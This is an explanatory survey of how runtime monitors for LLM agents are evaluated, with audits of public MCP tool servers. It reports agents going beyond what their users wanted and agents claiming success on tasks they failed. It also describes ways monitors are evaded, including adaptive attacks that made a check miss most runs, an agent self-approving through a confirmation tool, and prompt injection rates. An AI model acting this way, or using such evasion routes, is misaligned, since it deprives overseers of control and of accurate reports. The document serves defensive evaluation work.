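The choice of unit also affects the number of alerts. Axelsson also grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, two of them intrusions. At one false flag per 100,000 events, the site gets two true alerts and one false one. Precision is the same as with single records and there are a tenth as many alerts, as long as the detector's error rate is no higher on groups of ten than on single records.

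Security teams would probably rather review whole agent sessions than individual records. Suppose the million records come from 10,000 sessions of 100 records each, and two of those sessions were hijacked. The software raises an alert for any session with a flagged record. At one false flag in 100,000 records, the 20 true flags become two alerts, while the 10 false ones probably fall in 10 different sessions. The same detector's precision drops from 67% to 17%, because the earlier figure counted each intrusion ten times. At one false flag in 1,000 records, about 950 harmless sessions would trigger alerts.

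Grouping improves precision only if the detector can use the rest of the session to dismiss false signs. To bring precision back to two-thirds in this example, the detector could wrongly flag at most one session in 10,000.

Attacks on agents may be more common than this, but false alerts could still outnumber true ones. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) assumed that attackers had hijacked 2% of finished sessions. At that rate, one of their detectors would give 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

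In eleven published evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Tests like these make precision look much better than it would be in use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which concerns failures rather than attacks, precision was at least 97% on a test set in which 87% of runs had failed. By the paper's calculation, precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed, and 6% if one in a hundred did.

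How much this matters depends on the number of alerts as well as the share that are true. Suppose the property firm handles 1,000 requests a week and suffers one hijack a year. A detector that wrongly flags one request in 1,000 would raise about one false alert a week. Fewer than 2% of its alerts would be true, but someone could investigate them all. At a company with ten million requests a week, the same detector would raise about 10,000 false alerts a week.

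The person at the firm might also stop looking carefully long before the real attack. Axelsson cites research on power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

### Better monitors and better information

A better detector could lower the false positive rate and better logs could supply missing steps, but neither would show whether the hearing on Friday influenced the message to the contractor. However, Schneider's theorem applies only to monitors that have no information beyond the current run, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes that knowledge of how the system works can remove this limit. For an ordinary program, that knowledge could come from analysing the code. A language model has no readable code for its choices, so the practical option is to run the agent again. The firm could remove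 the hearing from a copy of the calendar, repeat the request with all outgoing communication blocked, and check whether the agent still offers Monday.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested this idea on leaks between customers of a shared service. An assistant states a personal detail that belongs either to the customer who asked or to someone else, and the details were chosen so that neither case looks more suspicious. Language models judging from one conversation scored 50.5% on average, where guessing scores 50%. Telling them to imagine a second run made no difference (50.4%). They averaged 90.0% when they received a real second run, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule for comparing the two runs.

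Xu also gives a limit on how well any monitor can do from one trace. If a monitor's score is the average of its success rates on leaks and on clean conversations, the best possible score is ½ + ½TV, where TV (the total variation distance) measures how much the traces of leaks differ statistically from clean ones. TV is 0 if the two are statistically identical, in which case no monitor can do better than guessing, and 1 if they never overlap.

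The language models did badly even when the evidence was in plain view. In some of Xu's tests, TV was 1 because a leaked detail was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these leaks, while nine language models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the detail was of the right kind raised the average for seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. A firm whose monitor misses leaks therefore shouldn't assume that they are impossible to detect in principle.

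An agent's answers vary from run to run, so the firm would have to run each version many times, and Xu shows that detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs. The firm also has to choose what to compare. In synthetic conversations, monitors that compared only the detail the customer had asked for caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but wrongly flagged 75.7% of clean conversations. A real agent has more ways to leak. If the firm compared only the day that the roof agent offered, it would miss a leak through the appointment time or the list of people copied in.

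## Controlled tests of runtime monitors

Researchers test a monitor on agent actions they have already labeled harmful or harmless, then calculate its detection rate and false positive rate. A thorough test also measures how long the monitor delays the agent and how much the checking costs. Few published tests report all four measures, and definitions of "false positive rate" vary between tests.

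### MI9 and its simulated agents

In August 2025, researchers at Barclays bank and Columbia University released *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), one of the most elaborate designs. The framework combines six mechanisms.

The framework starts with a risk index. An assessor scores the agent from 0 to 3 on each of twelve capabilities, four each for autonomy, adaptability (changing its behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (keeping memory between sessions). The index is the total divided by 36, and agents with higher scores get closer monitoring. The index measures an agent's capabilities regardless of what it is connected to, so an agent that books meeting rooms and one that trades shares could have the same score. Possible damage affects only the later choice of response.

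The second mechanism, telemetry, records cognitive events such as setting a goal or reading from memory, actions such as tool calls, and coordination such as messages to other agents. How much it can record depends on the agent's software kit, and some kits expose little more than the actions.

Authorisation monitoring then rechecks the agent's permissions as its goals change. If a retail banking agent starts to configure computer systems, it loses its administrator rights. It also tracks the permissions that an agent passes to agents it starts, and makes those permissions expire.

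The fourth mechanism checks sequences of events against rules, much like the verification rule for the roof agent. In the paper's example, a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the agent calling the transfer tool. Unless something holds the payment back, the monitor will report a breach after the money has gone. Wang and colleagues write that late records can cause missed violations but never false alarms. That seems wrong for this rule, because if the manager approves in time but the record arrives late, the monitor will report a violation that didn't happen.

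Drift detection compares an agent's recent behaviour with its usual behaviour when pursuing the same goal. For example, it would flag a compliance agent that began sending fewer alerts even though its stated task had not changed.

Graded containment offers four responses: monitoring the agent more closely with human checkpoints, blocking new plans, removing tools, and moving the agent to a simulated environment where its calls have no real effect. The responses are graded because an abrupt stop can itself do harm, for instance by leaving a trading agent's positions half hedged.

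The test involved no working agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,033 scenarios, 362 of them without an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the monitoring logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them. The baselines were two existing tools for recording what software does, OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, each combined with a rule engine.

MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, OpenTelemetry 93.98% and LangSmith 68.52%. MI9's reported "false positive rate" of 0.0121% is the share of alerts that were false, rather than the share of harmless events that triggered alerts. If this figure is an average over the scenarios, it could result from one scenario in which one alert in eight was false, with no false alerts in the others.

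These results are weak evidence about the software. MI9's detection logic uses fixed rules, but the test scored logs written by a language model, so the 99.81% depends on how accurately that model simulated MI9. The scenarios also contained cognitive and coordination events that MI9 is designed to record and that LangSmith did not receive, so MI9 would be expected to find more.

MI9's results for prevention were weaker. Even in these simulations, it blocked only 57.8% of attempted violations, though that was far more than OpenTelemetry (11.6%) or LangSmith (2.0%). Wang and colleagues give no figures for delay or cost. They acknowledge that real-time monitoring adds computing work, and that their framework still needs tests in live use and against attackers who target it directly.

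### Fixed rules for three kinds of agent

Other researchers have tested simpler monitors on working agents. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) created AgentSpec, a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For instance, a bank transfer could trigger a check on whether the recipient is a family member. If not, the agent would have to ask the user to confirm.

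The researchers tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions from a public benchmark. The agent wrote a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. The 58 programs in two of the categories did not contain the flaw that the instructions had asked for. Excluding those, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them through as harmless, so by their judgement about 83% of the alerts were correct. Every instruction was risky, so the test doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

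The test of a household robot agent included both hazardous and safe tasks. Without the rules, the agent carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, and in the worst category it did so 79% of the time. With the rules, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every breach of traffic law.

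Perfect scores like these are easier to get when the rule writers have already read descriptions of the hazards, as they had here. The results show that the language can express the hazards in the benchmark, but are much weaker evidence about hazards that nobody has described.

When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, using a tenth of the code and robot scenarios as examples, the rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code and prevented five of the eight driving offences. Some rules were too narrow, covering only the sensitive files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule against dangerous pouring that banned the robot from pouring anything, even water on a houseplant.

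Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, while the average run lasted 25 seconds for the code agent and 10 seconds for the robot. When a rule asks the user to confirm, the wait depends on how quickly the user responds.

### What the operating system adds

In *AgentSentinel*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that control a whole computer and measured how much a monitor misses if it relies on the trace alone. Their monitor tracks programs, files and network connections, and suspends any sensitive operation until fixed rules or a language model approves it.

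The researchers built 60 attack tasks and ran them with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average. AgentSentinel defended successfully in 79.6% of cases. This fell to 29.2% when the researchers removed the system-level record and let the judge read only the agent's conversation and tool calls. The rest of the monitor stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the missing information caused the drop, at least for attacks of this kind.

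The results behind the average range from 61.7% with GPT-4 Turbo to 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model served as both agent and judge, so the test can't separate the effect of a better judge from that of a better agent. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Hu and colleagues report a false positive rate of 10.8%, but every task in the test contained an attack. They counted a false positive when the monitor allowed a harmful operation and the first operation it blocked was harmless. They counted a success when it blocked every harmful operation, even if it also blocked harmless ones. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt normal work. Most of the false positives came from agents installing ordinary software packages, which such agents commonly do.

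The fixed rules settled 56% of the 4,990 operations that needed a check, in negligible time. Stored decisions settled another 14%, and 30% went to the language model, an average of 2.8 queries per tool call. Hu and colleagues describe the delay as generally brief but couldn't measure it accurately because network speeds varied too much.

*AgentSight*, which also records system-level events, has the opposite gap, since it measures slowdown but reports no detection rate or false positive rate. On three programming workflows, run three times each with and without the monitor, the slowdown was 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. Its evidence of detection is three case studies, in which it identified one planted prompt injection, one agent stuck in a loop, and one team of agents interfering with one another. A language model interprets the records in the background, so the slowdown doesn't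 include the time this analysis takes, and an attack might be over before the analysis is finished.

### Single calls and whole sequences

In theory, a monitor that keeps track of earlier steps can enforce rules that a check on each tool call alone cannot. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested five such rules by replaying recorded runs from public benchmarks. Each rule requires approval before a risky type of action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data out.

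The largest set of recordings came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads during its tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of 123 harmless runs.

On banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. False alerts were so common because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so a rule that requires an approval before every payment flags every payment, just as a single-call rule would. Because the data lacks useful history, the experiment can't show whether sequence rules work better than single-call rules.

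Another benchmark, STAC, contains 483 attacks, each made up of steps that look ordinary individually. The rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks. In one they missed, the agent called a confirmation tool itself before deleting data, and the monitor treated the call as approval. Ferrando's requirement that approvals come from a trusted program would prevent this.

An alert also has to come early enough to be useful. A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the AgentDojo attacks, on that call in 17.7%, and never in the remaining 29.9%. Early alerts typically came only one call ahead, which is enough for an automatic block but leaves a person very little time to step in.

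A monitor can also judge one action at a time while taking the earlier steps into account. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this on pairs of runs that differed only in what the agent did at a risky step. On AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, the model cut the success rate of attacks by 77.3% and lowered the task completion rate by 2.8 percentage points. If 30 attacks in 100 had succeeded before, about seven would still succeed.

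Judging a session as a whole may produce fewer false alerts. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal signals as it works, to detect users who want help with hacking. The monitor flagged about 18 (0.56%) of 3,217 harmless programming sessions. Language models that read each session as a whole flagged fewer. A continuous monitor has many more chances to raise a false alert in a long session, and the longest ran to about a million tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes). But a check made after a session ends can't prevent anything that happened during it.

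The same paper compared the monitors on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests. The continuous monitor separated the two groups best on average across all possible alert thresholds. At thresholds that flagged fewer than 10% of harmless requests, all three language-model judges did better. A firm with many requests and few attacks would need a threshold in that range, so it would pick the wrong monitor if it relied on the average.

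### Fixed rules and models as judges

Language models are much slower than rules and don't always judge better. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) concerns agents that report success on tasks they have failed. It compares the strongest of several language-model judges with a small statistical program trained on the wording of agents' runs. When each could flag 10% of runs, the small program found 72% of the false successes and the judge found 13%. Flagging runs at random would have found 10%. The program took about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds.

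The small program still isn't reliable enough to act alone, because half its alerts were false. The two methods also found partly different failures, so a firm might gain from using both.

A fast monitor can also do worse than random flagging. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a set of rules that takes seven microseconds per run and makes the agent withhold an answer when something looks wrong. In one comparison, it withheld answers on 186 tasks. The agent got 100 of those wrong in a control run without the monitor, a precision of 54%. But the agent got 70% of all tasks wrong, so withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 errors. This was partly because a rule for spotting suspicious numbers also matched numbered lists and dates. Many evaluations leave out a comparison with random flagging, which can make a precision of 54% look like a modest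 success.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks its user before running commands, and users approve nearly all of these requests. In "auto mode", a language model decides instead, using a quick filter and slower reasoning. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the results that tools return, so that neither can lead the model to a bad decision.

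The judge first makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. It reasons about the action at length only if that check flags the action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two together blocked 0.4%. However, on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second check raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

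With so few cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A fixed rule would have the same difficulty, because whether "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) permits overwriting its history depends on what the user meant.

### Tests closer to real use

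Anthropic's false positive rate comes from real tool calls, which makes it more useful than any figure from an invented scenario. But its employees may not be typical users, and the company was testing its own product. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an independent stress test of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, they wrote 128 scenarios around four routine maintenance tasks, varying how precisely the user described the job and how much damage a mistake could do. Of the 142 actions they judged unauthorised, 115 (81%) went through. The system also blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8%).

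The gap between 17% and 81% has at least two causes. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so they contained many more borderline cases than everyday work does. Also, only 160 of the 253 actions reached the judge, because auto mode lets an agent do some things, such as editing files inside the user's project, without a check. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the judge. A better judge would not have stopped those, but it might have stopped the other 64.

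Whether auto mode is an improvement depends on how well people review commands without it. In a test described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

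The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Even so, the decline within sessions is evidence that repeated requests make people less attentive, which matters for any plan that relies on a person to approve each action.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and people who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work.

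Live tests can also end with nothing to measure. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checked once a day for failures an agent had not reported. Its designers fixed their measures in advance and ran it for twelve days. It raised no alerts, so they could not calculate its precision as planned, and nobody found a failure it had missed. The trial showed that the monitor could run without overwhelming people with false alerts, but showing that it detects failures would take a longer trial, a busier system or deliberately planted failures.

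### Comparing the error rates

The false positive rates in these tests cannot be ranked against one another, because they count different things:

| Test | Harmless cases | What counts as a false positive | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI9, by Wang and colleagues | 362 invented scenarios | A wrong alert, as a share of all alerts | 0.0121% |
| AgentSentinel, by Hu and colleagues | None | An attacked task in which the monitor missed some harm and first blocked something harmless | 10.8% |
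| *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* | 123 recorded runs | A harmless run with at least one alert | 29.3% |
| *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* | 3,217 sessions | A harmless session with an alert | 0.56% |
| Auto mode, by Anthropic | 10,000 real calls | A harmless call that the system blocks | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, by Ji and colleagues | 111 actions | A harmless action that the system blocks | 19.8% |

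A monitor's error rate can look much lower per call than per run. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls and its errors are independent, an agent that makes 100 calls has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996^100). Per run, that is slightly worse than the 29.3% in the table. How much a wrong block matters depends on what happens after it. In auto mode, the agent gets the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way, and a person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

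Attacks are also far more common in most of these tests than in real traffic (about 65% of MI9's scenarios contained one), which inflates precision but does not necessarily distort the detection rate.

Some tests are too small to measure error rates precisely. *SentinelAgent* (2026) reports 100% detection, no false positives and a median delay of 1.86 milliseconds in one of its tests, which had only five harmful steps and 23 harmless ones. If the steps are independent, these results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55% and a false positive rate as high as 12%.

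### Attackers who adapt

Most of these experiments used attacks that were not designed with a particular monitor in mind. Real attackers can study a monitor and try again. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* found that an attacker who anticipated one simple check could make it miss at least 94% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. A stricter version of the check withstood the same attack with no loss of detection and no extra false alerts. Hu and colleagues tried five attacks on parts of their own monitor, each with four models, and the monitor withstood 17 of the 20 attempts. The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) lists large-scale evaluation against adaptive attackers as an open problem.

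Developers can approximate such an attacker by having outsiders look for weaknesses, fixing those weaknesses, and then testing again with attacks the developers haven't seen. Anthropic did this for auto mode with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. On the unseen attacks, the improved judge caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, seen and unseen, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. A second round of attacks designed against the improved judge might have raised that share again.

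Another test that Anthropic commissioned shows that a low attack success rate can be due largely to the agent rather than the monitor. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with the permission checks switched off, so there was almost nothing for the monitor to prevent. Attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where automatic review reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attackers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model, so the test did not include attacks designed for either company's monitor.

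## Audits of public tool servers

The property firm can examine the weather server itself as well as monitor the agent that calls it. Several researchers have audited many public MCP servers, and their results show what an integration audit tends to find and how often those findings are wrong.

Most studies of public tool servers used static audits, in which a program searches a server's published code and descriptions for signs of known weaknesses. The audit doesn't run the server, so one researcher can cover thousands without disturbing any of them. But the operator may be running different code from the published version, and a suspicious line may be harmless because no outside input can reach it.

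In a live audit, a program connects to a running server, requests its list of tools and sends it test inputs. This can show that a flaw can be exploited in practice, even if the server's code is secret. However, it covers only the servers that respond and the inputs the auditor thinks to try, and a careless test could damage someone else's system.

### Weaknesses in the official registry

Kraishan's census is a static audit of the official MCP registry, which held 21,643 servers in August 2026. About four-fifths of them listed a usable GitHub repository, and Kraishan obtained code for 14,353. A scanner found at least one weakness in 15.2% of these servers and at least one high-severity weakness in 11.1%.

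To estimate how many findings were real, the study included a manual check of 294 of them, 42 from each of seven classes. The scanner was right about 165, a precision of 0.56, but precision varied a great deal between classes:

| Weakness | Scanned servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without authentication | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
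| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure handling of passwords and keys | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Passes the caller's credentials to another service | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |

A dependency is unpinned if the server doesn't specify which version to load. The scanner can recognise this from one line of a configuration file. Command injection is a flaw that lets outside input run as commands on the server's machine. Recognising it requires working out whether outside text can reach the line that runs commands, which the scanner can't do by matching text patterns.

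The corrected share is the share of servers flagged multiplied by the precision. For command injection, the scanner flagged 152 servers, and the manual check found that 7 of 42 findings were real. That suggests about 25 vulnerable servers (152 × 7/42), or 0.18% of those scanned. With only 42 checks, the true precision could be from 8% to 31%. The real share may also be somewhat higher, because a server with several findings is more likely to have at least one real flaw, and because the correction leaves out flaws the scanner missed. The manual check found real problems in 2 of 120 files the scanner had passed.

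Those 120 files and the 294 findings make up the census's 414 hand-labelled items. One person labelled them all, following written rules and counting undecidable cases as false. There was no second rater, so it is impossible to tell how much the results depend on that person's judgement. This matters most for classes like command injection, where the correct label depends on how the program uses a value.

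The overall precision of 0.56 is an average that weights every class equally. Weighting each class by the number of servers flagged would raise it to about 0.68, because the two most common findings are fairly reliable. Kraishan's corrected estimate is that 7.6% of the scanned servers have a high-severity weakness. Most of these servers accept network connections without authentication, often because of a careless default setting.

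### Changes under an unchanged name

The registry keeps earlier versions of each entry, so Kraishan could also look for changes. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, their packages or the network address of their remote endpoint. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent drift. In 4.2%, or 370 servers, the endpoint had moved to a different host while the registry name stayed the same. The protocol does not notify installed clients of such a move.

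It is hard to infer intent from these figures. Kraishan's method counts every rewritten description as silent drift, so correcting a spelling mistake counts as much as giving the server a new purpose. An endpoint may move because an attacker has taken over the entry or because the developer has switched hosting companies. Kraishan expects that most of the 370 moves were routine.

The 4,547 servers that changed are 21% of the whole registry, so the figures don't mean that half of it is unstable. A server with only one version can't show a change. Among the servers that did change, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation would typically describe a server that had already changed. That goes too far, since a developer who publishes an entry and corrects it the same afternoon has probably done so before many people install it.

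Servers with silent drift were more likely to have a high-severity finding, with an odds ratio of 2.96. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 10% of the servers without silent drift had a high-severity finding, their odds would be 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. The odds for servers with silent drift would be 2.96 times that, or 0.33, which is a probability of about 25%.

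This association could arise without malice. The findings are mostly signs of carelessness, and Kraishan suggests that hurried development produces both the weaknesses and the frequent changes. Project size could also contribute, because a larger program gives the scanner more lines to match and a busier project publishes more versions to compare. A separate analysis in the census found that servers with more files were much more likely to have high-severity findings, but the ratio of 2.96 is not adjusted for size. It is also calculated from the scanner's raw findings, including the false ones.

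Silent drift is still a reason to check a server again, since the firm can detect it easily, without access to the code. Popularity is a poorer guide, because a server's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings.

These figures leave out changes to tool definitions, the most important kind, because registry entries don't include those definitions. If the weather developer added an instruction to a tool's description, the entry wouldn't change. For a server that users install as a package, an auditor could compare the code of two releases. For a remote server, the current definition may exist only in the server's reply to a client, so the auditor has to request the tool list, keep a copy and request it again later.

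### Vulnerable code and abandoned accounts

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. They scanned the code of servers listed in four of these and found 833 vulnerable ones: 377 in mcp.so, 148 in MCP Market, 151 in MCP Store and 157 in Pulse MCP. The scan didn't cover the other two registries, Smithery and npm, so dividing 833 by 67,057 would understate the rate. Li and Gao report rates from 1.2% in MCP Store to 4.4% in mcp.so. Some listings point to the same code, so the total may include duplicates.

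Li and Gao inspected by hand 41 of the mcp.so servers that their scanner had flagged as vulnerable and found four false positives, a precision of 90%. Even allowing for the small sample, that is far above the 17% that Kraishan measured for command injection. Their scanner links each flaw to the code that runs a tool, where the model's inputs arrive, which probably removes many false findings. They also accepted a finding as real if an unchecked input led directly to a dangerous operation, without testing it on a running server.

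Both audits found tool poisoning to be rare. Li and Gao identified 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions, most of them demonstrations of the attack. Kraishan found none in 14,353 servers and calculates that the true share is unlikely to be above 0.03%. However, the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, so that limit should be about 0.09%. Both scanners looked for known kinds of wording, which an attacker who had read the research could avoid.

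Li and Gao also found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 relied on GitHub redirecting visitors from a developer's old account name, which a stranger could also claim. Whoever claimed one of these names could publish new code behind a listing that users already trusted. A code scanner would miss this risk because the existing code may be harmless or no longer there.

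Li and Gao also searched 5,659 setup examples on mcp.so and found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had published by mistake. Five still worked, and someone who copied one might have been able to change the owner's code. Li and Gao reported the leaks to mcp.so and received no reply, but when they repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired.

### Probing servers on the internet

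Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, ran a live audit in July 2026. The audit drew candidate addresses from eleven sources, including registries, website certificates and internet scans. Over four runs, 640 different servers gave valid MCP replies, and Padilla put 414 of them through the full set of tests. (That this number matches Kraishan's 414 labelled items is a coincidence.)

The test software gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100. Padilla manually reviewed findings that scored 70 or more and, for the serious ones, tried a harmless demonstration on the live server. This confirmed 68 vulnerabilities, so at most 16% of the tested servers had a confirmed vulnerability.

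The evidence for these flaws varies in strength. In one case, a test input made a document-search tool return far more data than usual, which showed that the server was treating the input as part of a database command. The maintainer has since released a fix. In another, Padilla told a web-fetching tool to open an address inside Amazon's cloud that can supply credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, and Padilla concluded that the server could reach the address. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but an unanswered connection attempt can also cause a long wait, so the timing alone doesn't show that the server could obtain credentials.

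When Padilla wrote the paper, 19 of the 68 vulnerabilities were public. The other 49 were still confidential to give maintainers time to fix them, so outsiders could not check them.

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard way of granting a program limited access to an account. Padilla sometimes describes all 380 as unauthenticated, which overstates the problem, because a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or key. In the one run for which Padilla counted servers that let anyone call their tools, 106 of 464 (23%) did.

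The unconfirmed counts are weaker evidence than the 68 confirmed flaws, because Padilla has not measured the software's precision. The software flagged 47 servers for tool poisoning, while Kraishan's scanner found none in a much larger group. Part of the difference may be due to definitions, because Padilla's category includes servers whose tool list changes during a session without the notice that the protocol provides. A harmless server that loads its tools gradually could do that.

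Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review, but the servers could equally have been brief experiments. The disappearances show how quickly a list of audited servers can become outdated. Only nine of the 41 servers rated critical had disappeared, so the most dangerous ones seemed to last longer.

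### Turning findings into risk scores

A list of weaknesses doesn't tell the firm which to deal with first. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, calculate a risk score from two public catalogues maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. One catalogue describes types of software weakness and the other describes types of attack. The score multiplies likelihood by impact, as in a conventional risk assessment:

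- Likelihood is the product of how likely an attack is to succeed, how likely the weakness is to be exploitable, and the number of stages of development at which it can arise.
- Impact is the product of the attack's typical severity and the number of kinds of harm listed for the weakness.

Path traversal, a flaw that lets a caller reach files outside the intended folder, is rated 3, 3 and 1 for likelihood and 5 and 3 for impact. Multiplying these five ratings gives 135, which Kumar and colleagues report as 33.3 on a scale where the highest-scoring weakness gets 100.

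To score a whole server, they take a kind of average of its findings' scores that gives extra weight to high ones, and multiply it by log₁₀(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of findings. If every finding scores 30, a server with nine findings gets 30 and a server with 99 gets 60, so eleven times as many findings only double the score.

Some of the inputs have little to do with risk. A weakness that can arise at three stages of development isn't three times as likely to be attacked as one that can arise at only one. Like the severity scores in Kraishan's census, these scores are the same wherever the weakness appears. The weakness behind confused-deputy attacks scores only 5 out of 100, but Kumar and colleagues accept that its true risk depends on what the server can reach.

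Kumar and colleagues sort servers into five bands, from very low to very high, and most servers fall into the top two. But the scale runs from the lowest score in the sample to the highest, so a band shows only how a server compares with the others. Halving every score would leave each server in the same band.

Kumar and colleagues applied the method to 222 servers written in Python, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub, and found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%). Kraishan's figure was 15%. Much of the gap probably comes from the scanners. Kumar and colleagues combined several scanners, partly using search rules that a language model had drafted, and they don't report how many findings were correct. Missing authorisation and missing authentication made up almost half of their findings. A server that runs only on its user's computer may not need a login, because the operating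 system already keeps outsiders away.

### What maintainers do with reports

Finding a flaw reduces risk only if someone fixes it or stops using the server. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, studied how maintainers responded to 53 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. Maintainers fixed 41 of the vulnerabilities, treating 33 as a high priority. They replied to nine other reports without fixing the flaw and ignored three.

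Fixes took 37.3 days on average after the report became public. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped collecting data, so their final delays will be longer. Four of the 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable. The maintainers of Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into plain text, blocked requests to private network addresses, but a user then pointed out that the new check was easy to bypass.

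The firm should therefore test a fix before treating a finding as closed. It should also expect small projects to respond more slowly than these averages suggest, since the sample comes from public vulnerability records and popular servers. Most of the maintainers Padilla contacted were individual developers. Some released a fix within a day, while others didn't answer for weeks or had abandoned the project.

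Just over half of the 53 reports were about command injection, which Kraishan estimates affects 0.18% of scanned servers. Vulnerability reports are a poor guide to how common each kind of flaw is, because researchers look hardest for serious flaws and maintainers may never receive a formal report of a careless network setting.

### Pinning versions and definitions

With version pinning, the firm installs one exact release and refuses updates until somebody has reviewed them. This doesn't work for remote servers, and three of the tools in *ProbeID* changed even though the version number stayed the same. Pinning also keeps out security fixes until the review is done.

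The firm can also pin a tool's definition. Shen and colleagues recommend this because MCP has no built-in way for a client to check that a tool is still the one the user approved. When the user approves the tool, the client stores a hash, a short code computed from the text of the definition. If the text changes, the hash no longer matches, and the client asks for approval again. This also works for remote servers, as long as the change appears in the definition.

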